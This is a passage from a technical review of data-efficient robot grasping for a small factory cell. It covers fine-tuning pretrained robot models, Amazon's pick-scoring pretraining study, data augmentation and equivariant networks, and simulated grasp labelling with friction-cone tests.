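Overlooking the third row can leave a robot that rarely succeeds, as Cowling (2026) found in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* when adapting π0.5 to a cheap robot arm. π0.5 is a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Low-rank updates trained 2.7 million weights, or 0.07% of the model. The training loss stopped falling after about 4,000 steps, so the run looked finished, but the robot succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts. Training the whole part of the model that produces movements, with the same data and number of steps, gave 130 successes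 in 200 attempts. In a small trial, raising the learning rate tenfold took one low-rank model from 0 to 5 successes in 10 attempts, so low-rank updates may have failed only because of their settings.

Ferchau and colleagues had better results with low-rank updates on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They recorded 200 demonstrations of each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a bolt into a hexagonal recess, and tested every version of the model in 20 attempts per task. The score was the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Full fine-tuning scored 0.76. Low-rank updates with r = 32 came within two points of that and cut the memory needed for the weights and optimiser from 36.2 to 10.8 GiB.

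However, about 415 million of the 496 million weights trained in that low-rank version belonged to the vision encoder, which the team fine-tuned in full. The score fell to 0.43 when the vision encoder also had low-rank updates, and to 0.14 when it was frozen. Cowling's version succeeded with a frozen vision encoder. The scenes may explain the difference, since Cowling's robot had to find a green ball on a white mat, while Ferchau and colleagues' robot had to align bolts to the millimetre.

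### Amazon's multi-suction study

The most detailed evidence on pretraining for picking comes from the Amazon network that scores candidate picks. Wang and colleagues built it around MultiMAE, an image network that learns without labels by filling in randomly hidden patches of colour, depth and segmentation images. Segmentation images mark the kind of item at each pixel. To fill in a patch of depth from the colours around it, the network has to represent where one item ends and the next begins, which also matters for picking.

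The team started from a public MultiMAE pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and continued the pretraining on 343,000 images from Amazon's own picking robots. They then added layers that combine the image features with the position and orientation of a pick, and trained the whole network on the 275,000 labelled picks. They measured what each step contributed by leaving steps out and comparing the AUC on the 86,000 test picks. In the table, "generic" means ImageNet and "in-domain" means images from the picking robots.

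| Pretraining | Encoder while training on the 275,000 labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trained | 80.44 |
| Generic, colour only | Trained | 81.84 |
| Generic, all three image types | Trained | 84.43 |
| Generic, then in-domain | Frozen | 87.89 |
| Generic, then in-domain | Trained | 90.60 |
| Shallow model with engineered features | Not applicable | 86.56 |

Without pretraining, the network scored a failed pick above a successful one in about 20% of random pairs. The full procedure reduced this to 9.4% with the same labels. Even 275,000 labels did not make up for missing pretraining. The frozen encoder pretrained on in-domain images also beat the generic encoder fine-tuned on all the labels. In this study, pretraining the encoder on in-domain images therefore mattered more than fine-tuning it on the labels.

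The team also tested the final version on working robots, making about 17,000 pick attempts in a week. They estimate it could reduce missed picks by 38% compared with the previous method, but multi-picks by only 2%.

#### What the 1% result means

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 3,400 unlabelled in-domain images for pretraining, 1% of the total, and reached an AUC of 87.90. The second stage of training still used all 275,000 labels, so the result does not show that the network can learn to pick from 1% of the data.

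In this experiment, a few thousand unlabelled images from the right place did provide more than half of the benefit of in-domain pretraining, 3.5 of 6.2 points. A bracket cell that takes one image per attempt would record 3,400 images in eight and a half hours of picking, with no labelling. We can't tell from this experiment how much those images would help a plant with 700 labels.

Another of the team's experiments varied the number of labels from 1% (about 2,750 picks) to all of them. MultiMAE outperformed three other pretraining methods with every number of labels tested. All four methods used in-domain images, so the experiment doesn't show how much pretraining itself helps when labels are few.

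#### Training on 8,461 picks

The study's closest match to a small factory's situation is a test on picks that a robot chose at random, which include many partly covered items. This set has 8,461 training picks, which would take about 21 hours to collect at the bracket cell's pace, and 2,644 test picks. The team trained the pretrained network and the shallow model on the random training picks, the 275,000 ordinary picks, or both, and tested every version on the random test picks.

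| Labels used in training | Pretrained network | Shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,461 random picks | 86.28 | 82.92 |
| 275,000 ordinary picks | 85.87 | 83.58 |
| Both | 88.06 | 85.16 |

The test picks include only about 490 failures, so each score could be off by roughly 1.5 points. The pretrained network's lead of 3.4 points after training on 8,461 picks is probably real, since both models were tested on the same picks. Its scores of 86.28 and 85.87 are too close to tell apart, so 8,461 labels of the right kind worked about as well as 275,000 of a different kind. But the network was pretrained on 343,000 images from the same type of robot, which a small plant would not have.

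### Why engineered features lost their lead

The shallow model in these comparisons is the type that chooses picks for Robin, and it beat a deep network in Amazon's earlier work. A network that works from pixels has to learn from data that the number of suction cups touching the surface affects whether a pick holds, while the shallow model is given that number and only has to learn how much it matters. For a similar reason, hand-made features beat networks trained from scratch on photographs of cars.

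Wang and colleagues first confirmed the earlier finding that frozen encoders pretrained on generic photographs do clearly worse than the shallow model. Three methods that used in-domain pretraining, but only on colour images, also fell short, scoring between 84.85 and 85.88 against the shallow model's 86.56. After the same length of pretraining on colour images, depth images and images marking the pick location, the network reached 87.97 even when it received only colour images afterwards. When it received all three types afterwards, it reached 90.08.

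How the network received the pick location also made a large difference. When it was given the whole scene and averaged the features of all patches, it scored 85.76, because it could hardly tell which item the robot was going to pick. Cropping the images around the target item and marking the pick point raised the score to 90.51. The crop relies on a separate segmentation network. Amazon's engineers still used their own knowledge to design these inputs, but they left the features to the network.

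The pretrained network's advantage also depends on how varied the items are. The shallow model's features were designed for packages, which are mostly boxes, bags and envelopes. On a package dataset with 100,000 training picks, the pretrained network beat it by only 1.8 points (88.28 against 86.50), compared with 4.0 points on the much more varied warehouse items.

Pretraining can also add very little. When the team froze an encoder pretrained on images of warehouse items and used it for packages, it scored 85.43, less than a point above a network without pretraining (84.54) and below the shallow model. A frozen encoder pretrained on generic photographs scored 86.99. Training the item encoder further on the package labels raised its score to 87.40. Images from another robot in the same company can thus produce worse frozen features than ordinary photographs, so a plant should test a supplier's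 encoder on its own parts before freezing it.

The case for a small model is stronger for the bracket cell than it was for Amazon, because the cell's parts all have the same shape. A dozen features, such as the bracket's tilt, the space beneath the fingertips and the distance to the bin wall, may capture most of what determines whether a pick succeeds. Boosted trees can learn from 700 labels in seconds and score candidates quickly, whereas Amazon's network takes about 0.7 seconds to score 128 candidates on a data-centre graphics card. It makes sense to train the trees first and replace them only if a pretrained network does better on held-out picks.

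### Pretrained grasp models and robot policies

A plant can start from a network that already predicts grasps instead of a general image network. Such models learn mostly from simulation. *GraspGen-X* (Han, Chao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than 2 billion simulated grasps with 32 computer-generated grippers. The input includes 12 numbers that describe the space the fingers sweep through as they close, so the model can propose grasps for a gripper it never trained with. On simulated tests with ten real gripper designs, an earlier version scored 0.506 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and coverage, compared with 0.398 for the common shortcut of shifting grasps predicted for another gripper. Such a model would help a plant that makes its own gripper fingers, but with a score of about 0.5 it could still make many errors.

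Fine-tuning a pretrained grasp network on a few labels may not improve it much. In simulations reported in *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 attempts per object category raised a network's success rate from 92.9% to 93.5%.

Vision-language-action models go further and control the whole movement. They combine a network pretrained on images and text with a part that produces arm movements, which developers have pretrained on recordings from many robots. Adapting one to a new task means fine-tuning it on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. Cowling's experiment shows most clearly how many demonstrations this takes. The task was to put a green ball into a basket and ignore two red ones. The comparison model, ACT, had no pretraining on robot data, though its image encoder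 started from ImageNet weights. Each result in the table comes from 40 attempts.

| Demonstrations | π0.5, pretrained on robot data | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 (40%) | 1 (3%) |
| 25 | 28 (70%) | 11 (28%) |
| 50 | 27 (68%) | 18 (45%) |
| 100 | 30 (75%) | 37 (93%) |
| 200 | 29 (73%) | 35 (88%) |

Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but there was no sign of an advantage from 100 onwards. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 could be due to chance, and Cowling warns against interpreting π0.5's flat curve as a limit of the model. Training always ran for 6,000 steps, so with 200 demonstrations each recorded frame was used only about twice. The experiment also covered only one task and ten arrangements of the balls.

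SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model, succeeded in only 56 of 200 attempts, and in 94 of the attempts the arm never started to move. The operator stayed still for about the first 2.8 seconds of the recordings, and some models apparently learned to do the same. Cutting these seconds from the recordings raised the success of Diffusion Policy, another model with the same problem, from 3 in 110 attempts to 49 in 150. Removing idle time is easier than collecting more demonstrations, and it is worth checking for this problem before attributing failures to the pretrained model.

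How demonstrations are made also matters. *DATAFARM* (2026) fine-tuned a version of π0.5 on movements from planning software instead of a person. Ordinary planner movements solved the tasks but helped the model only a little. Movements adjusted to resemble the pretraining data worked much better, giving a success rate of 57%, close to the 62% from human demonstrations. On one task, 20 adjusted movements raised success from 0% to 65%, and 80 raised it to 85%.

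No single model is the best starting point for every robot. *LM-X* (2026) compared models on seven real tasks with 20 attempts each. After training on the same demonstrations, π0.5 averaged 36.4%, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 50.7% and the new LM-X model 73.5%. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used 40 to 200 demonstrations for each of four tasks. There, π0.5 was the strongest of the existing models, at about 61%, but a new model reached 75.1%. NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 in November 2026 and said it needs only five demonstrations per task, according to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026).

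### How far they help on industrial parts

The recordings used to pretrain robot models show mainly household objects, so results on balls and cups may not carry over to a factory. Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, tested this on car parts, using two robot arms with human-like hands. The team, from Mimic Robotics and BMW, compared π0.5 with its new model, FLUX-mimic, and with a small policy for each task. The small policies had a pretrained image encoder but no pretraining on robot data. Each result comes from 20 attempts, or 18 for the wire harness.

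| Task | Small single-task policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a control unit on a bracket | 50% | 0% | 85% |
| Inserting a control unit into a fixture | 35% | 30% | 85% |
| Sorting foam parts from a bin into slots | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Routing a wire harness | 55.6% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Average | 52.6% | 27.6% | 82.8% |

On average, π0.5, which was pretrained on large amounts of robot data, did about half as well as the small policies. Most of that data came from robots with two-finger grippers, and the team had to replace the part of the model that outputs movements to suit the hands. On a second pair of arms with two-finger grippers, π0.5 matched FLUX-mimic at 60% on two of the tasks. Pretraining may not be the only cause of the poor result, since one π0.5 model had to learn all four tasks, while each small policy learned only one.

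FLUX-mimic starts from a model that predicts how a video will continue. On the foam parts, it succeeded in 45% of 40 attempts after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. After one hour, π0.5 reached 2.5% and the small policy 7.5%. Two hours would hold around 370 demonstrations at the average recording length in the team's collection, about 20 seconds. However, the video model had already trained on that entire collection of industrial recordings, including those of the test tasks. FLUX-mimic therefore had many in-domain images but few labels, the reverse of Amazon's 1% test. Together, the two results suggest that unlabelled recordings from the plant are worth collecting early. Some of Chisari and colleagues' recordings came from people doing the work by hand in gloves with cameras, so a plant could gather such recordings without stopping a robot.

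A pretrained network can still fail often after fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 for a trial in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, where the robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours, and after each round of training collected more for the failures they had seen. The final success rate did not meet their expectations. They don't state it, but their breakdown of failures fits 13 failures in each of two trials with 30 bags, which would be a success rate of about 57%.

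In 65% of the failed attempts, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot took several bags at once. Only 15% involved a poor grasp. Zhu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag, and pretraining can't supply information that the cameras don't record.

None of these results on industrial parts shows a failure rate near the bracket cell's limit of one stop in about 630 attempts. Even the 95% success rate on foam parts means two failures in 40 attempts, and a perfect score in 20 attempts is too small a sample to show that the limit is met. The nearest published figure is for Generalist's GEN-1, which, according to The Robot Report, packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and sorted car parts for over an hour. These were the company's own demonstrations, and blocks are an easy case.

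In production, a model can be useful long before it reaches that level if it replaces a worse one. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Polish company's claim that a vision-language-action model roughly halved the number of times its robots in customers' warehouses needed human help. The company gives no counts. Halving the bracket cell's stops from 1% to 0.5% of attempts would raise its availability from 75% to 86%.

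## Augmenting the data and building in symmetry

Unlike pretraining, which uses images from elsewhere, augmentation adds altered copies of the plant's own recordings, with correct answers that follow from the originals. If the camera looks straight down, a grasp that held would also have held with the bin and the grasp both turned by 90 degrees. The engineers can therefore rotate the recorded image and the grasp together, without using the robot.

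Let g stand for such a change, gx for the changed input and gy for the correct answer that goes with it. Augmented training averages the loss over a set G of changes as well as over the n examples:

augmented training error = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/|G|) · Σ_g ℓ(f(gxᵢ; w), gyᵢ)

Here |G| is the number of changes in the set. With 700 picks and four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees), the sum has 2,800 terms. Training programs usually apply a random change each time they use an example, which gives the same average in the long run.

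The 2,800 terms still come from 700 picks and contain no new piles, but they rule out some of the solutions that fit the original data. The two-weight model, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, had a single training example, x = (1, 2) with the answer 5, and many pairs of weights fitted it. Suppose the engineers know that swapping the two inputs never changes the answer. They can then add x = (2, 1) with the answer 5, and only w₁ = w₂ = 5/3 fits both examples.

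### One grasp, turned by 90 degrees

In *Pix2Act*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of augmentation. Invariant augmentation changes the image but not the robot's action, for instance by adding noise or changing the lighting. Domain randomisation does this to simulated images. Equivariant augmentation changes the image and the action together, for example by turning the bin.

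Suppose a network receives the whole image of the bin and predicts a grasp. Positions are in millimetres from the image centre, with x pointing right and y pointing up. A counterclockwise turn of 90 degrees moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x) and adds 90 degrees to every angle:

| | Recorded grasp | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp point | (30, 10) | (−10, 30) |
| Direction in which the fingers close | 20° | 110° |
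| Finger opening | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| Outcome | Held | Held |

If a program rotates the image but leaves the grasp point at (30, 10), the label refers to whatever now lies there, perhaps the bare floor of the bin. If it moves the point but leaves the angle at 20 degrees, the fingers close along the bracket instead of across it. A bracket 30 mm wide and 90 mm long fits a 50 mm opening only across its width, so the grasp labelled "held" would drive the fingers into the metal. Neither mistake causes an error message, but drawing the grasps on a few dozen altered images is a quick way to find both.

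If a gripper has two identical fingers, turning it by 180 degrees swaps them and leaves the grasp the same, so grasps at 110 and 290 degrees should have the same label.

The bracket network from the earlier examples uses the patch of the depth image around a proposed grasp to score that grasp, rather than predicting one itself. If the software always aligns this patch with the gripper's fingers, rotating the bin and the grasp together doesn't change the patch. Adding rotated copies to the training data then gives the network nothing new, except for copies rotated by a half turn, which swaps the fingers. Researchers call this alignment canonicalisation.

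### Changes that make the label false

Mirroring is safe for a gripper with two identical fingers, because the mirrored scene could occur and the mirrored grasp would work in it. If one finger is longer than the other, the mirrored example describes a different gripper from the one the plant uses. Mirroring also makes the data unreliable for a pose estimator, because it can turn a left-hand bracket into a right-hand one.

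Enlarging an image can make its grasp label wrong, because the bracket gets bigger but the gripper doesn't. A 45 mm flange fits between fingers that open to 50 mm. After a 20% zoom it measures 54 mm and no longer fits, but the grasp is still labelled a success. Changing the contrast of a depth image also changes the measurements, since the pixel values are distances. A 10% stretch turns 30 mm of space under the fingertips into 33 mm.

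Shifting needs care when the patch is centred on the grasp. A patch moved by 10 mm represents a grasp 10 mm further along the bracket, which may miss. Shifts no larger than the arm's positioning error are fairly safe.

With three-dimensional data, software can also tilt the scene, but gravity still points down. Real brackets would slide off a steeply tilted pile, and a grasp that holds a level bracket may let a tilted one twist out of the fingers. Song, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping*, argue that objects on a table usually stand or lie because of gravity, so their orientation varies mostly by rotation about the vertical axis. They built only that rotational symmetry into their network.

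As with sensor errors, false labels do the most harm when failures are rare. If 1% of the recorded picks failed and zooming turns 2% of the successes into grasps that would fail, the altered copies contain about twice as many failures labelled "held" as failures labelled correctly.

The engineers should also split the data before augmenting them. If a rotated copy of a training pick ends up in the test set, the test score will be too high.

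### Four wooden figures

Peric and Engler also tested whether augmentation would help their small network, which had overfitted to its 500 depth images of each of four wooden figures. Their program randomly zoomed images by up to 20%, mirrored them, shifted them by up to 10% and changed their contrast by up to 10%. The labels stay correct here because a larger or mirrored cone is still a cone, but several of these changes would make a grasping network's labels wrong.

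| Network | Passes through the training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 100 | 99.17% | 66.24% |
| Small network with augmentation | 1,000 | 91.17% | 81.87% |
| Siamese network with augmentation | 500 | 99.01% | 90.21% |

Augmentation cut the generalisation gap from 33 points to 9. Training accuracy fell because the network had to fit constantly changing images instead of 2,000 fixed ones. The augmented network also trained for ten times as many passes over the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. But longer training alone would probably not have helped the unaugmented network much, since it already fitted almost every training image.

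#### How a Siamese network compares pairs

A Siamese network takes two images and predicts whether they show the same thing. It runs both through the same layers with the same weights, which turn each image into a list of numbers, 50 in this case. It then calculates the distance d between the two lists and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·d + b)))

Training adjusts the layers so that two images of the same figure score near 0 and two images of different figures score near 1. The formula that Peric and Engler print leaves out the adjustable numbers a and b. Without them, two identical images would score 0.5 instead of near 0.

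To classify a new image, the program measures its distance from a stored reference image of each figure. If the distances are 0.4 to the cube, 2.1 to the cone and more to the other two, it classifies the image as a cube. A plant could in principle add a new part by storing one more reference image, but the experiment did not test this, because the test images showed the same four figures as the training images.

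Pairing the images gives the network more to learn from. The 2,000 training images form almost 2 million pairs, about a quarter of which show the same figure twice. The pairs overlap heavily and show only four figures, so they are much less useful than 2 million separate examples. Pairing also made each pass through the data take ten times as long.

The 90.21% may not be comparable with the 81.87%, because Peric and Engler tested the Siamese network by pairing test images. If they scored each pair as "same" or "different" and both kinds were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when choosing among four figures. A network that judges 90% of pairs correctly could also do better or worse than 90% at naming a figure, since naming requires the right reference image to be the closest of four.

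#### Learning from a larger network's answers

In another experiment, Peric and Engler trained networks to mark which pixels belong to the top surface of a figure, using 7,500 images of eight figures moving on a table, 70% of them for training. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover. A network with 80,485 weights scored 85.72%, and one with 7,753 weights scored 67.54%. They then trained the small network mainly to reproduce the large one's probabilities, with the true labels making up only 10% of the loss. This method, called knowledge distillation, raised the small network's score to 81.27% without any new images. It may have helped because a probability, such as 60% at the edge of a figure, contains more information than a yes or no.

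#### Estimating rotation from one image per object

The robot also has to know how far a figure is turned. Peric and Engler photographed each of three figures once from above, rotated each image on the computer in half-degree steps, and trained a small network to estimate the angle. This gives 720 training images for a figure with no symmetry.

Angles are awkward training targets because 359 and 1 degrees are almost the same direction but very different numbers. The network therefore output the cosine and sine of the angle. If a figure looks the same after a quarter turn, multiplying the angle by four before taking the cosine and sine gives 10 and 100 degrees the same target.

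In the first version, the two outputs could each take any value between −1 and 1. In the second, they had to form a vector of length 1, as the cosine and sine of an angle always do. An output of (0.3, 0.4), for instance, becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction.

| | Free output | Output of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 4.28° | 1.25° |
| Largest error | 21.46° | 5.63° |
| Share of test images within 2.5° | 54.91% | 90.65% |

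The second version gained 36 percentage points by using a fact of geometry, without any extra photographs. For a bracket 80 mm long, an error of 2.5 degrees moves the ends by 1.7 mm, and the second version's largest error moves them by 3.9 mm.

The test set was made of rotated copies of five new photographs per figure, so the percentages are based on only 15 photographs. The figures were the same as in training, and the networks were tested on the assumption that another program had already located them. Peric and Engler did not measure how often a robot using any of these networks picked a figure up.

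### Symmetry inside the network

Forcing the output to have length 1 builds a known fact into the network itself. Engineers can do the same with the rule about turned bins. A network f is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every input x and every change g in a chosen set. On the left, the program turns the image and then predicts a grasp. On the right, it predicts a grasp from the original image and then turns the grasp. In the example above, both routes must end at (−10, 30) with an angle of 110 degrees, whatever the weights are. When the answer should stay the same, as with the probability that a turned grasp holds in a turned bin, the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), and the network is invariant.

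Ordinary image networks are already at least approximately equivariant to shifts because their layers slide the same small filter across the whole image. A layer can extend this to quarter turns by learning one filter and applying it in four orientations. Take a two-by-two patch of heights at the edge of a bracket, with 9 mm in both left cells and 1 mm in both right cells. A filter that adds the left column and subtracts the right gives 16. Its copies, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, give 0, −16 and 0. If the patch itself turns by 90 degrees, the four results become 0, 16, 0 and −16, which are the same numbers moved along by one place. The next layer can therefore get the strength of the edge from the numbers and its direction from their order. If every layer preserves this pattern, the whole network satisfies the equation.

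Augmentation encourages a network to follow the rule, but the network may still break it on new images. An equivariant network follows the rule on every image, including those unlike anything in the training data, but only for the chosen set of changes. A network built for quarter turns still has to learn what a 30-degree turn does.

A plant that already has an ordinary network can get the same guarantee without retraining. The program runs the network on all four turns of the image, turns the four predictions back, and averages them. This takes four times the computation. It works for maps of scores but not for single grasp points, because the average of two good points may lie between two brackets.

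### Learning to grasp in 600 attempts

In *Sample Efficient Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm with a two-finger gripper to grasp, starting from random weights and without simulation. The robot moved 15 objects from one tray to another and back, and labelled its own attempts. One network chose the grasp point from a depth image, and a second chose the angle from a crop around that point. Training took 600 attempts, or about an hour and a half.

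The team then tested the system on objects it had never grasped, and compared it with two ordinary networks trained on the same number of attempts with eight rounds of augmented training after each one:

| Network | 15 easy new objects | 20 hard new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Ordinary, one output per gripper angle | 82.8% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary, image turned for each gripper angle | 61.8% | 52.5% |

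Each figure is the average of four training runs, with 100 test grasps per run. The equivariant system failed less than a third as often as the better ordinary network on the easy objects, and half as often on the hard ones.

The equivariant system used augmentation too. The network that chose the grasp point was equivariant only to quarter turns and reflections, but the gripper could turn in steps of 22.5 degrees, so Zhu and colleagues added eight rotated and shifted copies of every attempt. The system also had its own loss function and rule for choosing attempts. To separate these effects, they removed the parts one at a time in simulation. Performance fell most when they replaced the equivariant layers with ordinary ones, and augmentation made up for only part of the drop.

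During testing, the team also had the system train briefly on each failed grasp before trying again, because a network with fixed weights might repeat the same bad grasp. The system discarded these weight changes after the next success.

Berscheid's robot needed 23,000 attempts to reach 96.6% on wooden cylinders, so reaching 95% on unfamiliar objects after 600 attempts is remarkable, even though the two tests differ. The bracket cell could make 600 attempts in an hour and a half. But learning soon slowed. In simulation, the success rate reached 93.9% after 1,500 attempts, and Zhu and colleagues call it disappointing that fast learning did not lead to a higher final rate. At the cell's pace, a 5% failure rate means 20 failures an hour, which is tolerable only if the robot clears nearly all of them itself.

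Symmetry can't replace information that the camera fails to record. In *On Robot Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the training with transparent objects, many of which do not show up in depth images. With colour images and black trays, the robot grasped new transparent objects in 83.3% of attempts. During training, the same method's success rate was more than 40 percentage points lower with depth images, and more than 30 points lower with white trays.

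### Where the symmetry breaks

Turning an object and its grasp together doesn't change the outcome as far as the gripper and object are concerned, but the rest of the cell can make a difference. If the arm sags when it reaches across the bin, for example, a certain grasp might succeed 99% of the time on the near side and 91% on the far side. A half turn of the image swaps the two sides, so an equivariant network whose only input is the image has to give both grasps the same score, at best about 95%, however many attempts the engineers record. Augmentation with half turns pushes an ordinary network towards the same mistake. The engineers can avoid it by giving the network the distance from the arm's base as a separate input that the turns leave unchanged.

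Huang and colleagues point out a similar limit for turning the gripper by 180 degrees. With parallel jaws, this only swaps the fingers, so the grasp is the same, but the arm's joint limits may prevent it from reaching both orientations. For example, a wrist that can reach 110 degrees may not be able to reach 290.

The camera's position can also break the symmetry. A camera that looks into the bin from one side records the near faces of the brackets and leaves gaps behind them. Rotating its image by 90 degrees moves the gaps to a side where this camera would never produce them. The rotated examples may still help, but they no longer show scenes that will occur in the cell.

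### Equivariant layers compared with augmentation

Song and colleagues tested both approaches on networks that predict 6-DoF grasps from a three-dimensional grid of the scene. On a real robot with a cheap depth camera, their equivariant version of GIGA, an existing network, succeeded on 64 of 75 grasps from piles, compared with 44 of 72 for the original. For objects standing upright close together, the equivariant version succeeded on 69 of 78 grasps and the original on 66 of 86, a difference that could be due to chance.

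Only part of this gain comes from symmetry, because the team also improved the network in other ways. In simulation, the network with equivariant layers succeeded on 93.7% of grasps, compared with 90.9% for an otherwise identical network without them, and it had a quarter as many weights. Its advantage over other methods also depended on how noisy the depth images were. With less noisy simulated images, several other methods did as well or better, although the best of them on upright objects was also equivariant.

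Song and colleagues found that augmenting the data with all four quarter turns generally made a second type of ordinary network perform worse. They suspect this was because the network had to learn four versions of the task with the same number of weights and the same amount of training. The four turns also add no new shapes. In the comparison based on GIGA, the equivariant network did best overall across different amounts of data, but the augmented network cleared slightly more objects at 80% of the data. A plant that adds augmentation should therefore also allow longer training, and check on validation data that the augmentation helps.

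*Pix2Act* is evidence that augmentation can work better than built-in symmetry. Huang and colleagues placed two cameras on the gripper and trained a network to predict the path of four points on the gripper in each camera image. Because the path is predicted in the image, they could augment the data by rotating the image and path together, without any three-dimensional calculation. On ten simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the network averaged 75.2%, compared with 63.1% for the best equivariant network, and came first on seven of the tasks. When the team removed the augmentation on four tasks, the average fell from 69.3% to 51.0%.

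This shows that a network can exploit symmetry without specialised layers if its output turns with the image. It doesn't show that augmentation is better than equivariant layers in general, because the two systems also represent movements differently. When the same network predicted three-dimensional movements instead of paths in the image, its best score on those four tasks was 55.5%.

With plenty of data, equivariance may bring speed instead of accuracy. *EquiGQNet* (Seo, Won and colleagues, 2026) trained grasp-scoring networks on about 2.5 million simulated examples. One version used canonicalisation, turning the scene into line with the gripper and processing it again for every candidate grasp. It reached 91.37% accuracy and took 7.2 seconds to plan a grasp. The equivariant version processed the scene once and turned the resulting features instead, reaching 91.23% accuracy in 0.48 seconds.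 Both versions use the same symmetry, so one would expect similar accuracy.

On a real robot, the equivariant network succeeded in 120 of 126 attempts (95.2%) and picked 230 household objects an hour. An older network that processes the scene again for each grasp succeeded in 109 of 115 attempts (94.8%) but picked 153 an hour.

Augmentation barely mattered in Amazon's multi-suction study. Wang and colleagues randomly shifted the crop around the target item by up to 25 pixels and varied its size, always keeping the item in view. They applied the same crop to the colour image, the depth image and the image marking the pick point. With 275,000 labelled picks, this raised the AUC from 90.40 to 90.60. A dataset that large already shows items in a great variety of positions, and the network's pretraining had also included random crops. With 700 picks, the bracket cell has much more to gain from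 augmentation.

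## Training on simulated grasps

Simulation can produce a pile of brackets that nobody has recorded, which augmentation can't do because it alters existing recordings. Software drops digital models of the parts into a virtual bin, tests grasps on them and renders what the camera would see. Fraunhofer IPA's *Deep Grasping* project trained its networks in such a virtual bin before transferring them to real robots.

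### From CAD model to candidate grasp

A network that grasps one known part can be trained on a single CAD model, but one that must handle unknown parts needs thousands of shapes. To build GraspFactory, Srinivas and colleagues randomly selected 33,710 models from a public collection of more than a million.

Software then proposes grasps, usually by antipodal sampling, which looks for pairs of points on opposite sides of the part. The GraspFactory program chooses a point on the surface and sends three rays into the part, nearly perpendicular to the surface. If a ray meets a surface facing the opposite way, the two points can serve as finger contacts. The program aligns the fingers with these points, tries four approach directions 90 degrees apart, and discards any pose in which the gripper would cut into the part. This left 391 million candidates, too many to simulate, so the team grouped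 similar grasps and kept 2,000 or 5,000 per object, depending on the gripper.

### The friction-cone test

A formula can judge a candidate from geometry alone. A finger that presses on a surface with force N can also push sideways, but it slips if the sideways force exceeds μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. The total force can therefore lean away from the perpendicular by at most

φ = arctan μ

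The directions within this angle form the friction cone. Two fingers hold a part by pushing towards each other along the line between their contact points, so that line has to lie inside both cones. Let v be the vector from the first contact point to the second, and n₁ and n₂ the outward perpendiculars at the two points. The grasp passes if

angle(−n₁, v) ≤ φ and angle(n₂, v) ≤ φ

Suppose the fingers touch the parallel sides of a bracket 30 mm wide, but one finger touches 10 mm further along than the other. Then v = (30, 10), n₁ = (−1, 0) and n₂ = (1, 0), and the line between the contacts is arctan(10/30) = 18.4 degrees from the surface normal at each one. With μ = 0.5, φ is 26.6 degrees and the grasp passes. If oil lowers μ to 0.3, φ falls to 16.7 degrees and the same grasp fails.

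The test leaves out how hard the gripper squeezes, whether the part's weight twists it in the fingers, and whether the arm can reach the grasp.

### Testing grasps in a physics simulator

GraspFactory tests grasps in a physics simulation. A virtual gripper closes on the part and moves it around, and the grasp counts as good if the part is still between the fingers at the end. About 59% of the tested grasps passed for one gripper and 42% for the other.

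In *GraspIT*, Koch, Karakurt and Sers (2026) measured how often grasps that pass a geometric test fail in simulation. They took 2.28 million grasps that had passed the test and made a simulated arm reach for the object, lift it 20 cm, shake it sideways and swing it. In 11.5% of cases the arm found no workable path to the grasp. Only 36.7% of the grasps passed every stage, and another 38.8% failed only at the final swing.

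The share of grasps counted as good depends on the standard the engineers choose. Koch and colleagues count a grasp as good if it holds the part through the lift with little slipping, and 83% met this standard. A plant whose robot swings parts quickly to the next machine should use a stricter one.

Simulation takes computing time, but it tests grasps much faster than a robot does. Han and colleagues tested 175 million grasps in about 8,700 hours of graphics-processor time, or 5.6 grasps per second on each processor. The bracket cell takes 9 seconds per grasp.

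In the last step, software renders each scene as a depth or colour image from a virtual camera and pairs the image with the labelled grasps. Training then proceeds as it would with real data.

### Dex-Net 2.0

*Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017), an influential early system of this kind from Berkeley, used a formula to label up to 100 grasps on each of 1,500 object models. It averaged the formula's result over random errors in the positions of the object and gripper, and over friction coefficients scattered around 0.5. For example, the skewed grasp on the bracket needs a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.33. If μ varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the grasp passes in about 95% of draws.

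The team rendered depth images, added noise, and cropped a small patch around each grasp, rotated to line up with the gripper's fingers. They trained a network with 18 million weights on 6.7 million of these patches to score proposed grasps.

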